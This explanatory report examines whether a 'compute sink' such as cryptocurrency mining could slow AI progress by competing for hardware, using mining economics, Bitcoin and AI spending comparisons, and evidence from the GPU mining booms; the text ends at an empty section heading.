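# Whether soaking up the world's compute would slow AI: the evidence from cryptocurrency mining

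## What a compute sink is and what it would have to do

A compute sink is a lasting use of computing hardware that takes up capacity without benefiting the developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Compute means computing capacity, measured either by the operations that chips can perform or by the number of chips of a standard type. AI progress uses a lot of compute, and a few people have wondered whether a large enough sink could slow the most advanced AI projects by leaving them short of hardware.

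Nobody has built a compute sink to slow AI. The nearest thing to one is cryptocurrency mining, in which computers rapidly perform calculations whose answers have no other use. Between 2010 and 2022, many miners used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel and that also run video games and AI. Miners' demand for GPUs surged and sank with coin prices. Most of it vanished in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency mined on GPUs, ended mining in a change called the Merge. Those booms and that sudden stop are the main evidence on how a compute sink affects hardware markets.

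People who want to slow AI fear what it might do. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that someone who expects a machine to seize control of the world could either build a harmless machine that does so first or keep the dangerous one from existing. Grace thought the second option deserved at least some consideration while the danger remained unclear. A compute sink would be an odd way to slow AI, but it has one advantage over treaties and licences, since anyone with enough money can buy chips without asking a government.

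### How AI development uses compute

To train a model, a developer runs text and other data through a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and corrects them slightly after each batch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator (a data-centre chip built for AI), performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about five weeks. With half as many chips, the developer would have to wait ten weeks or train a smaller model. Analysts often state a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity.

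A hundred thousand chips is a realistic figure for training a cutting-edge AI system. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superhuman AI, gives the number as more than 100,000. Developers also need chips to run smaller experiments to find better methods, and to answer users' requests.

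Better methods matter because compute is not the only input. A more efficient algorithm lets a developer train an equally capable AI with less compute, or a more capable one with the same amount, according to the same page. Efficiency matters even at Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, where the shortage had reached the company's own researchers in April 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia GPU shortage impacts even Nvidia's own research teams* (2026). Bryan Catanzaro, who works on Nvidia's Nemotron models, told Fortune that "in a supply-constrained world, efficiency is also intelligence". He did not expect efficiency to reduce demand for chips, since people find new uses for a thing once it takes less to run, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

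### How proof of work absorbs it

Bitcoin and similar currencies keep their ledger as a chain of blocks, each a batch of transactions. Under proof of work, miners use computers to compete for the right to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. A miner combines the proposed block with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If that number is below a target, the miner wins. Otherwise, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. No known method is faster than guessing, but anyone can check a winning guess with a single calculation.

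The winner collects the block reward, which is made up of new coins and any transaction fees. The hash rate is the number of attempts that a machine, or the whole network, makes each second. A miner with one per cent of the network's hash rate can expect to win about one per cent of the blocks.

The scheme is interesting as a sink because the network automatically adjusts how hard the puzzle is, a setting called the difficulty. Unchained, a Bitcoin company, explains on its blog that Bitcoin's software readjusts the difficulty so that 2,016 blocks always take about two weeks, or one block every ten minutes. If miners double their machines, blocks briefly arrive every five minutes, until the difficulty doubles and the old pace returns. The network then runs twice the hardware but pays out the same number of coins as before. The design doesn't limit how much hardware miners can add, but they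 stop adding machines when their share of the reward no longer covers the cost.

The wasted computation protects the ledger, because anyone who wants to rewrite it has to out-compute the honest miners. The more those miners spend, the more an attack costs. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, calls Bitcoin's expenditure "intentionally useless" because it secures the ledger but produces nothing of value outside it. Pass contrasts this with proof of useful work, in which solving the puzzle also performs a calculation that someone wants done. A coin of that type is not a compute sink to the extent that its mining does calculations for AI developers.

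Whether a purchase creates a compute sink therefore depends on what the computation is used for, not on who pays for it. Voltage Park, a cloud-computing organisation backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb, bought $500 million worth of Nvidia chips. A buyer trying to slow AI might have locked them in a warehouse, but Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that Voltage Park planned to lease 24,000 H100s to outsiders who wanted to train AI. Its purchase therefore moved hardware from one supplier of AI computing to another. A real sink can also stop being one. Bitcoin mining companies run warehouses of specialised computers, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Where AI meets blockchain* describes how they are now turning over the power and cooling at those sites to AI.

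### From chip design to data centre

An AI accelerator passes through several companies before it is used. Nvidia, AMD or Google designs the chip. A foundry, which makes chips for other firms, then produces it on a silicon wafer in a factory called a fab. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant mounts these stacks beside the processor on a common base so that data can move between them quickly. Server makers build the packages into machines, and an operator installs the machines in a data centre, which needs a building, network equipment, cooling and a lot of electricity.

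A shortage at any stage of hardware production holds up every later stage. Capacity expands at different speeds at different stages, and a fab takes years to build. A sink takes hardware from AI only at the stages that its machines share with AI's. For example, a gaming card and an AI accelerator may compete for wafers at the same foundry but use different kinds of memory.

How much a new buyer raises prices and how much other buyers lose depend on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity supplied or demanded for a one per cent change in price. In an imaginary market of 1,000 chips a month, each one per cent rise in price leads makers to produce 15 more chips (a supply elasticity of 1.5) and existing buyers to take five fewer (a demand elasticity of 0.5, ignoring the minus sign). If a sink then buys 100 chips a month, the price has to rise by five per cent, with 75 of those chips coming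 from new production and 25 from the other buyers. If makers cannot expand production at all, the price has to rise by 20 per cent and the other buyers lose the full 100.

Displacement is the amount of hardware that AI developers go without for each unit the sink takes. When all the other buyers are AI developers, it equals the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. That gives 0.25 in this market and 1 when supply is fixed. Displacement is lower if some of the other buyers are gamers who stop buying before AI companies do as prices rise.

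### Where the idea came from

People have written little about the idea of a compute sink, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The forum's index page *Cryptocurrency & Blockchain* lists a question that Dawn Drescher posted on 28 February 2021, "How might cryptocurrencies affect AGI timelines?", with 40 comments. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of the mental work that people can.

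Drescher mainly asked whether deflation could slow AI by reducing investment, which would not require miners to outbid other buyers for chips. Bitcoin then made up about 0.7 per cent of the total value of the world's currencies, and all cryptocurrencies together about 1.1 per cent. Drescher supposed that the market might grow tenfold or a hundredfold within about five years. If companies then earned more by holding appreciating coins than by investing in production, innovation might stall. Technology companies might put their cash into coins instead of compute or staff, which would give safety researchers extra years.

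Some commenters thought that even a hundredfold rise would leave cryptocurrency as one more large asset class, with little effect on the rest of the economy. Another expected a boom in coins to draw money and talent out of safety research as fast as out of AI development, so safety research would not catch up. Drescher answered that safety researchers care less about profit and so would be slower to leave.

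One commenter replied that mining could speed up AI through its effect on hardware. The commenter argued that mining was a major force behind the design of GPUs and specialised chips. It caused shortages, but it also paid for more fabs and more powerful GPUs, which made AI research cheaper in the long run. The commenter also said that software written to run mining on GPUs would carry over to AI, and that Bitmain, a maker of mining chips, had already used its money and chips to enter the AI market. Drescher found this plausible enough to include in a summary of the thread, and added that steady mining demand might smooth out chip sales. On that reasoning, someone who wants to slow AI should promote coins that don't use proof of work instead of building a compute sink.

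The idea of a compute sink appeared a year later, in a reply to a LessWrong post. In *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, MrPointy (2022) asked what would happen to AI timelines if GPU production fell by 95 per cent for a few years, or if GPUs merely stopped getting faster. MrPointy noted that few organisations would have to agree, because design was concentrated in AMD and Nvidia and production in Taiwan Semiconductor. If their leaders acted against their business interests, the world might gain "a few months or a year", or perhaps nothing. The effect was uncertain because the hardware market would hardly matter if AI companies spent little on hardware compared with researchers. LessWrong lists the post under 5 April 2022 with a score of minus three and a single comment.

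In that comment, the commenter first objected that Nvidia would have to stop functioning as a business and that any company that didn't go along would profit enormously. The commenter then offered an alternative. If cryptocurrency prices kept rising exponentially and every scheme except proof of work proved flawed, a growing share of the world's computation would go into mining, and AI research might slow because less hardware was left for it. The commenter acknowledged that the opposite might happen, since the same demand would strengthen the incentive to make faster GPUs sooner.

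The proposal is one paragraph long and came with a rebuttal. Nobody seems to have published a fuller plan to slow AI by buying up or wasting compute. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) comes closest, but it proposes the more direct step of getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. Suppliers can build another fab when a buyer pays more, but they could not respond to Krueger's policy that way. However, the policy needs governments to carry it out.

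### Five conditions

For a sink to slow AI, five things have to hold together.

1. The sink has enough money, year after year, to buy hardware on a scale that matters beside the purchases of AI companies. A mining sink gets its money from block rewards, so its budget moves with the price of the coin.
2. It takes the same hardware that AI needs, or else uses up something scarce that goes into that hardware, such as wafers, memory or electricity. Miners prefer whatever chip solves their puzzle most cheaply. For Bitcoin this is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip built for a single task.
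3. Supply does not catch up. Chip makers who see a lasting new customer may expand, and the question is how much they add and how soon.
4. AI buyers give way. When chips run short somebody goes without, and it has to be the AI developers, rather than gamers, other businesses or the miners themselves.
5. AI capabilities depend on the hardware lost. If developers can make up the difference with better algorithms, or by moving chips from less important work, they lose hardware without losing much time.

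The case fails if any one of these five fails. Partial weaknesses also multiply. In the imaginary market above, a sink that bought 100 chips left the other buyers with 25 fewer. If AI developers bore half of that loss, they would have 12 or 13 fewer chips. If also only half of the sink's purchases were of a kind that AI could use, they would have about six fewer.

A sink that fails the third condition can leave AI developers with more compute than they would have had without it. This happens if the sink's demand leads manufacturers to build more capacity than it absorbs, or to release better chips earlier. A sink that fails the other conditions, because it has too little money or buys the wrong chips, leaves AI development roughly where it was.

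## How much hardware a mining reward can pay for

Miners pay for their machines out of the block reward, so the reward limits how much hardware a mining sink can hold.

### The free-entry condition

Anyone may join a proof-of-work network, so miners keep adding machines until one more would only just cover its costs. Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, states this as an equation:

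N × c = R

In the equation Nc = R, N is the number of machines, and c and R are the cost of one machine and the total reward over the same period. Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, used the equation to ask how valuable Bitcoin could become before it was worth attacking. Rearranged as N = R / c, it also gives the number of machines a reward can pay for. If a network pays out $1 million a day and a machine costs $5 a day, miners will run 200,000 machines.

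Better machines don't reduce the total that miners spend. If a new model does the same work for $2.50 a day, miners end up running 400,000 of them and still spend $1 million. *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (2019) applies the same reasoning to cheaper electricity, which brings in more miners and leaves the total cost unchanged. According to product data that Cocco and Marchesi (2016) collected for *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market*, a dollar of mining hardware bought about 6,000 times as many guesses per second in September 2015 as in September 2010. The difficulty rose as miners added the extra guesses.

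Mining difficulty does not limit spending. Ma, Gans and Tourky show in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* that free entry alone determines how many resources a given reward attracts, and that difficulty affects only how long the network takes to process transactions. A proof-of-work network can therefore absorb any number of machines if its coins are worth enough. Apart from transaction fees, the reward, R, depends only on how many coins the network issues and their price.

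The condition describes real miners fairly well. The free-entry model in Prat and Walter (2021), *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, accurately predicted the network's computing power from Bitcoin's dollar price. The condition doesn't hold every day, though. Budish's simple version assumes that miners can easily put their chips to another use, which, as Budish points out, isn't true of Bitcoin's ASICs. Miners can't recover what they spent on ASICs by quitting, so after a crash they keep mining as long as the reward covers the electricity.

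A fixed budget also makes a mining sink weaker than the imaginary one in the previous section, which bought 100 chips a month whatever they cost. If the cost of a machine rises by ten per cent, the same reward supports about nine per cent fewer machines, so a mining sink shrinks as it pushes up chip prices.

### Hardware, electricity and rent

Only part of the reward buys hardware. Budish writes the cost of a machine per period as c = rC + e, where C is the purchase price, r is the fraction of that price the owner has to recover each period (for depreciation and a return on the money), and e is the cost of electricity.

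In early December 2026, electricity cost most or all of what a Bitcoin mining machine earned, leaving too little for miners to order many new ones. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compared two Bitmain machines, assuming power at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer one, the S21 XP, earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 of electricity. That left 77 cents, or 15 per cent of revenue, to pay for the machine and everything else. An older S19K Pro earned $2.28 a day and used $3.31 of electricity, so its owner would do better to switch it off.

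Miners spend a larger share of their rewards on hardware in better times. Prat and Walter found that miners had invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment. Budish (2023) reports in *Trust at Scale* that in 2021 and 2022 Bitcoin miners earned about $36 million a day and used about $10 billion of specialised hardware. Each dollar of yearly reward therefore supported about 75 cents' worth of hardware.

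Miners may also spend more on hardware than today's reward seems to justify, because a mining machine is worth more when the coin's price is more volatile. Yaish and Zohar (2020), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, treat a machine as a bundle of options, since its owner can choose each day whether to run it. In their example, a coin costs $400 today and will either double or halve tomorrow, and a machine can mine one coin tomorrow with $250 of electricity. If the price were certain to stay at $400, the chance to mine that coin would be worth $150. Because the price is uncertain, the chance is worth about $183, since the owner gains $550 if the coin doubles and can leave the machine off if it halves.

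The purchase price matters so much because miners can switch off a machine when running it would lose money, so running costs alone never give it a negative value. In the model in *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026), the network would have no finite size if hardware were free, because one more machine would always have a positive expected profit.

The split is very different for AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the largest known AI data centre has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. That is $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, including its share of the building. The electricity to run one all year costs roughly $700 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. If owners have to recover a quarter of the purchase price each year, a reasonable assumption for equipment that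 lasts about six years, then c is about $13,200 a year and electricity makes up only five per cent of it. People who mined a coin on AI accelerators would therefore spend most of the reward on the same hardware that AI developers want.

Miners could also rent such chips from a cloud company. The equation stays the same, with the rent as c, and the miner needs no capital up front. On the figures above, the owner would have to charge about $1.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent to break even. Renters would take chips that are already running, rather than compete for new ones as buyers do, and would hand them back as soon as mining stopped paying. A large renter would also need the owners' agreement, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

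### Bitcoin's budget beside AI's

Bitcoin issues 3.125 coins per block and adds about 144 blocks a day, or 450 coins a day and about 164,000 a year. On 30 November 2026 a coin cost $58,576, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained*. At that price a year's new coins are worth $9.6 billion. Miners also collect transaction fees, but new coins have historically made up most of the reward.

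The AI industry spends far more than Bitcoin's reward. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, and Bitcoin's reward is 1.3 per cent of the upper figure.

| Price of one bitcoin | New coins per year, in dollars | Share of $740 billion |
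|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $7.4 billion | 1.0% |
| $58,576 (30 November 2026) | $9.6 billion | 1.3% |
| $67,128 (14 November 2026) | $11.0 billion | 1.5% |
| $250,000 | $41 billion | 5.5% |
| $1,126,000 | $185 billion | 25% |

CoinLab's *Bitcoin mining cost and miner capitulation explained* gives the price for 14 November. The budget has kept falling since the end of that month. Belov reports that revenue per unit of computing power fell 27 per cent in the week to 6 December. Some of that drop may come from higher difficulty rather than a lower coin price, so the yearly total was probably between $7 billion and $8 billion. AI companies' budgets don't change that much in a week.

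A bitcoin would have to cost about $1.1 million for the yearly mining reward to equal a quarter of the four companies' spending, and that leaves nothing for electricity. Bitcoin's software caps the supply at 21 million coins, most of which already exist, so together they would be worth more than $20 trillion. The total is so large because Bitcoin issues new coins slowly, at about 0.8 per cent of the existing supply each year. Each extra dollar of yearly reward therefore requires the existing coins to gain about $120 in value. A cryptocurrency that issued five per cent a year could pay for far more hardware at the same total value, but its holders would face steady dilution.

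Four companies' capital spending is an imperfect measure of what the world spends on AI. It leaves out every other company and includes spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, said only that most of its $220 billion was for its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, which would make Bitcoin's share even smaller.

The comparison also overstates what Bitcoin can spend on hardware, because it sets the whole mining reward, part of which pays for power, against AI's construction costs. Google said that 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. If the other three companies divide their money the same way, the four will spend about $480 billion on hardware in 2026. If every bitcoin miner had the newer of Belov's two machines, miners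 would together have little more than $1 billion a year left after paying for power, or about 0.2 per cent of the four companies' hardware spending.

A single AI developer now spends more on compute than the Bitcoin network pays miners in new coins. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, which is about the value of the new bitcoins issued in a year.

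### When mining had more money than AI

Five years earlier, Ethereum's mining reward at its peak was running at a higher annual rate than Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Ethereum paid miners two new coins per block in 2021 and added about 6,500 blocks a day. Near the coin's peak price of roughly $4,800 in November of that year, the daily reward was worth about $62 million, or $23 billion a year if the price had held. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 was $10.6 billion, including sales of chips used for work other than AI.

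At its peak, Ethereum's annualised mining reward was more than twice the yearly data-centre sales of the main AI chip supplier. Bitcoin's $36 million a day added $13 billion a year, although that money went to ASICs. The peak was brief, and Ethereum's average reward over the year was lower. Even so, mining rewards in 2021 could pay for a compute sink big enough to matter to AI, without anyone having designed them for that purpose. The Merge ended Ethereum's mining reward less than a year after the peak, and any other sink that depends on a coin could lose its funding in the same way.

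### Why the share keeps shrinking

AI has since outgrown any reward of that size. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the total capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Cuofano's newsletter article *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025.

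Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed a little but is still very fast. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts growth in compute capacity over the most recent year at 2.6-fold. At that last rate, the two estimates of the stock would grow to between 40 million and 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

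If Bitcoin's $9.6 billion a year went to miners who used AI accelerators instead of ASICs, they could keep about 730,000 H100-equivalents running at $13,200 a year each. That is roughly as many as the largest AI data centre has, but less than two per cent of the world's stock. At the current rate of growth, the industry adds that much capacity in about a week.

The sink's share of new hardware falls mainly because AI spending rises, not because chips get faster. Miners who keep buying new accelerators get the same improvement for their money as AI companies do, so their share of purchases falls only as fast as AI spending rises. The four companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald, who thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely. Chips that the sink already owns lose share faster because they don't improve. A sink that held two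 per cent of the world's compute and then stopped buying would have less than 0.8 per cent a year later.

Bitcoin's issuance is also falling. The number of new coins per block halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The last halving was in April 2024, and the next is due in 2028. If the coin's price stayed at $58,576 and the four companies' spending levelled off at $1 trillion, the next halving would cut the reward from one per cent of that spending to half of one per cent.

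Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has nearly tripled in two years. If it grew as fast for another four years, Bitcoin's price would have to rise about seventeenfold, to about $1 million, to keep the reward at 1.3 per cent of their spending after the halving. Spending may well grow more slowly, but even if it didn't grow at all, the price would have to double at every halving to keep that percentage the same.

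### The cost of building a sink on purpose

A government or a rich donor could buy chips without creating a coin and leave them idle, which saves on buildings and electricity. Voltage Park spent $500 million on 24,000 H100s, or about $21,000 each, compared with $50,000 per chip for a complete data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars, although the newest chips each do the work of several H100s.

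If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, taking one per cent of them off the market would cost between $8 billion and $20 billion. A few of the world's richest people could afford that once. But a year later those chips would make up only about 0.4 per cent of the total, and the buyers would need more to keep one per cent off the market.

A quarter of the stock would be ten million H100-equivalents. Buying them would cost between $210 billion and $500 billion, even if such an order didn't raise prices. Renting them at the break-even rate would cost about $130 billion a year. Companies outside the five largest owners held only 29 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, so the renter would have to rent nearly all of those companies' chips, or persuade Google and Microsoft to lease out chips they want for their own AI.

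To keep its quarter share, the sink would then have to spend a third as much as everyone else on new capacity. If AI companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the sink would need more than $300 billion that year. No foundation gives away anything close to that. A large government could borrow it, but the money would not build anything useful.

A donor who didn't want to run data centres could pay the reward of a purpose-built proof-of-work coin, and miners would buy the hardware. Under free entry, miners spend about a dollar on mining for each dollar of reward. This would be much cheaper than pushing up the price of Bitcoin, where most of the gain would go to people who already own coins. But it would cost at least as much as buying the chips directly, and the donor would have less control over what miners bought.

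All these prices assume that AI developers lose one chip for every chip the sink takes. With the displacement of 0.25 from the imaginary market in the previous section, the sink would have to take four chips to deprive them of one, which would cost four times as much. Even if the sink removed a quarter of the world's AI compute, growth of 2.6 times a year would restore the original total in less than four months.

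## What the graphics-card mining booms did to prices, supply and AI research

Ethereum's miners spent much of their reward on the same graphics cards that gamers and many researchers wanted. The miners' demand for these cards surged in 2017–18 and again in 2020–22, and collapsed both times.

### Two booms

Miners had already caused a smaller shortage in 2013, when people still mined Bitcoin on GPUs. Nvidia's investors described it in a complaint, which the American appeals judge Fletcher (2023) summarised in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*. Cards from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, sold for up to three times their usual price. Bitcoin then lost more than 70 per cent of its value, and miners dumped their used cards on the market.

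Ether, Ethereum's coin, cost less than $10 at the start of 2017 and more than $1,400 at its peak a year later. Miners bought Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards in huge numbers. Nvidia's gaming revenue for the quarter that ended in April 2018 was $1.72 billion, 68 per cent more than a year earlier. Coin prices were already falling by then. In November 2018 Nvidia forecast a year-on-year fall in quarterly revenue and blamed cards left unsold after the boom. Its shares fell 28.5 per cent in two trading days.

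The second boom was bigger. Ether rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to $4,000 in May 2021 and peaked that November. The boom came during the pandemic, when more people than usual wanted a gaming computer and chip factories could not keep up. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a high-end card with a list price of $699, sold for up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*.

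### How many cards miners bought

Nobody recorded which cards went to miners, so every figure for their purchases is an estimate. The best-known come from Jon Peddie Research, a firm that has counted graphics-card shipments since 1985. It estimated that miners bought over three million cards worth about $776 million in 2017, according to PC Gamer's *Cryptocurrency miners bought 3 million graphics cards worth $776 million in 2017* (2018). AMD gained the most from those sales. In *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards worth $500 million in the first quarter of 2021, or 25 per cent of shipments.

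The firm's method starts from the attach rate, the number of graphics cards sold for every 100 PCs. Gamers mostly buy a card with a PC or to put in one, while mining farms buy cards without PCs. If card sales rise faster than PC sales, the method treats the excess as mining. Suppose people buy ten million PCs in a quarter and the normal attach rate is 30 per cent. Expected card sales are then three million. If makers ship four million, the method attributes the extra million to miners.

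The attach rate fell from 100 per cent in the 1980s to about 34 per cent in 2014. It then jumped to as much as 70 per cent in the first boom, dropped to 25 per cent, and was back at 50 per cent in early 2021. The size of the surplus at that point depends on what the normal rate would have been. If it was still 25 per cent, half of the cards sold were surplus. If it was 37.5 per cent, a quarter were.

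The method can also mistake gamers for miners. A gamer who puts a new card into an old PC raises the attach rate just as a miner does, and there were good reasons to upgrade in late 2020. New cards were much faster than old ones, and many people were stuck at home with government stimulus money to spend. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Peddie acknowledged that the general shortage of parts had made the model less precise than in 2017, partly because resellers were using bots to buy cards and hold them for a higher price. The method can also undercount miners, because it misses amateurs who bought a whole PC for mining and gamers who mined while they slept.

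The 25 per cent figure probably covers only high-end and midrange cards. Peddie's charts plot only those, and they exclude laptops and workstations. If 700,000 cards were 25 per cent of shipments, makers shipped 2.8 million that quarter. But they shipped about 73.6 million desktop cards between October 2020 and March 2022, or some 12 million a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. At that rate, 700,000 cards would be about six per cent of all desktop cards shipped in a quarter.

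Other estimates for the second boom are much higher. Kharif and Pan (2022) reported in *Ethereum Mining Is Going Away, and Miners Are Not Happy* that Ethereum miners had spent about $15 billion on GPUs. The figure came from Bitpro Consulting, whose business included buying graphics cards. Tom's Hardware divided it by the average price of a card in 2021, $1,056, and got 14.2 million cards over 18 months. That is 19 per cent of desktop cards, or roughly ten per cent of desktop and laptop GPUs combined. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, published two more estimates in June 2022. Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research thought miners had bought $3 billion worth of cards since the start of 2021, and Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird thought they had bought as much as 35 per cent of consumer cards during the run-up.

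Ethereum's hash rate gives a rough check on these numbers. A week before the Merge, the network was making 874 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3060 Ti, a popular card with miners, makes about 60 million, so the network's hash rate was equivalent to 14.5 million such cards. Kharif and Pan wrote in June 2022 that the hash rate had almost doubled in a year, which implies that miners added the equivalent of seven to nine million cards in that time. Ferragu's $3 billion could buy that many only at about $400 each or less. That was the 3060 Ti's list price, but resale buyers were paying more than $1,000 in the summer of 2021. Some of the added hash rate came from older cards, gamers' own PCs and a few ASICs. Even so, miners probably bought several million cards a year, and Bitpro's figure looks more accurate than Ferragu's.

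Ethereum miners could afford the graphics cards. They earned $18 billion in 2021, $1 billion more than Bitcoin miners, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022).

Makers also sold 49 million desktop cards in 2021, the most in four years. If miners took 19 per cent of them, everyone else still got about 40 million. Gamers queued overnight outside shops because demand had grown more than supply.

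### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia sells its chips to card makers, so it could not see who ended up with each card. In 2022 this led to a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. The case covered two quarters of 2017, when Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52 per cent and then 25 per cent higher than a year earlier. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) found that Nvidia had information that mining was a significant factor in this growth but did not tell investors. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were buying gaming cards, and employees had estimated the effect from various assumptions. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

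An analyst at RBC Capital Markets estimated Nvidia's mining revenue between April 2017 and July 2018 at $1.95 billion, according to Williams's *NVIDIA May Have Understated Crypto Revenue By More Than A Billion Dollars*. Nvidia's own figure was about $600 million. Investors sued Nvidia over the same period, and the two sides signed a $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026. It still needs a court's approval, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G.

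Even Nvidia couldn't say how many of its cards miners had bought, so nobody can calculate exactly how many cards other buyers missed out on, but prices are easier to observe.

### How closely card prices followed the coin

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, began with a simple model. If a miner is the buyer who sets a card's price, competition pushes that price up to what the card can earn:

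C = a × H × E × T

Here C is the price of the card, H is its hash rate, E is the price of Ether, T is the time the owner expects to mine, and a is the amount of Ether a miner receives per unit of hash rate. If gamers value the card at more than it can earn from mining, they set its price instead, and the price of Ether drops out of the equation. Wilson therefore expected coin prices to affect the prices of only those cards that gave miners the most hash rate for their money.

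The data came from StockX, a resale site that handles only unused cards. Wilson took daily prices for four of Nvidia's own-brand cards from 3 June to 1 September 2021 and compared the 90 daily changes with those in Ether's price.

| Card | List price | Average resale price | Resale price per million guesses a second | Change in card price for a 1% rise in Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | $17.05 | 0.19% |
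| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | $17.85 | 0.05% (not significant) |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | $16.97 | 0.22% |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | $19.05 | 0.08% (not significant) |

As Wilson had expected, of the four cards, only the prices of the two that were the best value for miners, the 3080 and the 3060 Ti, followed the price of Ether. But changes in Ether explained only about eight per cent of the daily variation in the 3080's price and three per cent in the 3060 Ti's. When Wilson extended the sample to 4 December 2021, the 3080's coefficient fell to 0.15 and the 3060 Ti's was no longer distinguishable from zero. Wilson suggested that the approaching end of Ethereum mining had weakened the connection.

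The equation on its own implies a coefficient of one, since doubling E doubles C. Several factors likely explain why the measured coefficient is so much smaller. Other miners respond to a higher coin price by adding machines, which raises the difficulty and reduces a. A miner who plans to run a card for a year has little reason to pay ten per cent more for it because Ether rose ten per cent in one day. Gamers were also bidding for the same cards.

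Torres-González (2025) found slower adjustment for an AMD card in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, which uses daily Amazon prices for the RX 6700 XT in the United States, Germany and Japan from April 2021 to April 2022. The study tests for cointegration, in which two prices each wander without settling but the gap between them keeps returning to normal. In the long run, a one per cent rise in the price of Ether went with a rise in the card's price of 0.31 per cent in the United States, 0.33 in Germany and 0.60 in Japan. The same-day effect was indistinguishable from zero in all three countries. The card's price closed 8 to 14 per cent of the gap each day, so half of it was gone in five to nine days.

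Wilson found a same-day effect and Torres-González did not, perhaps because StockX matches bids and offers continuously, while a seller on Amazon posts a price and revises it later. Slow adjustment would also explain why The Economist described second-hand card prices as moving "nearly in lockstep" with Ethereum while Wilson's daily figures show a weak link.

The long-run figures are less secure than they look. Torres-González judged the American result, a test statistic of −3.20, against a cut-off of −2.87, which suits an observed market price. For an estimated gap, the usual five per cent cut-off is about −3.34, and the American result misses it. The German and Japanese results pass comfortably, but the study's own tests suggest that the card's price did not wander in those two countries, in which case cointegration is the wrong model. Together, the studies make a coefficient between 0.2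 and 0.6 plausible but do not narrow the range further.

### Mining, the pandemic and other causes

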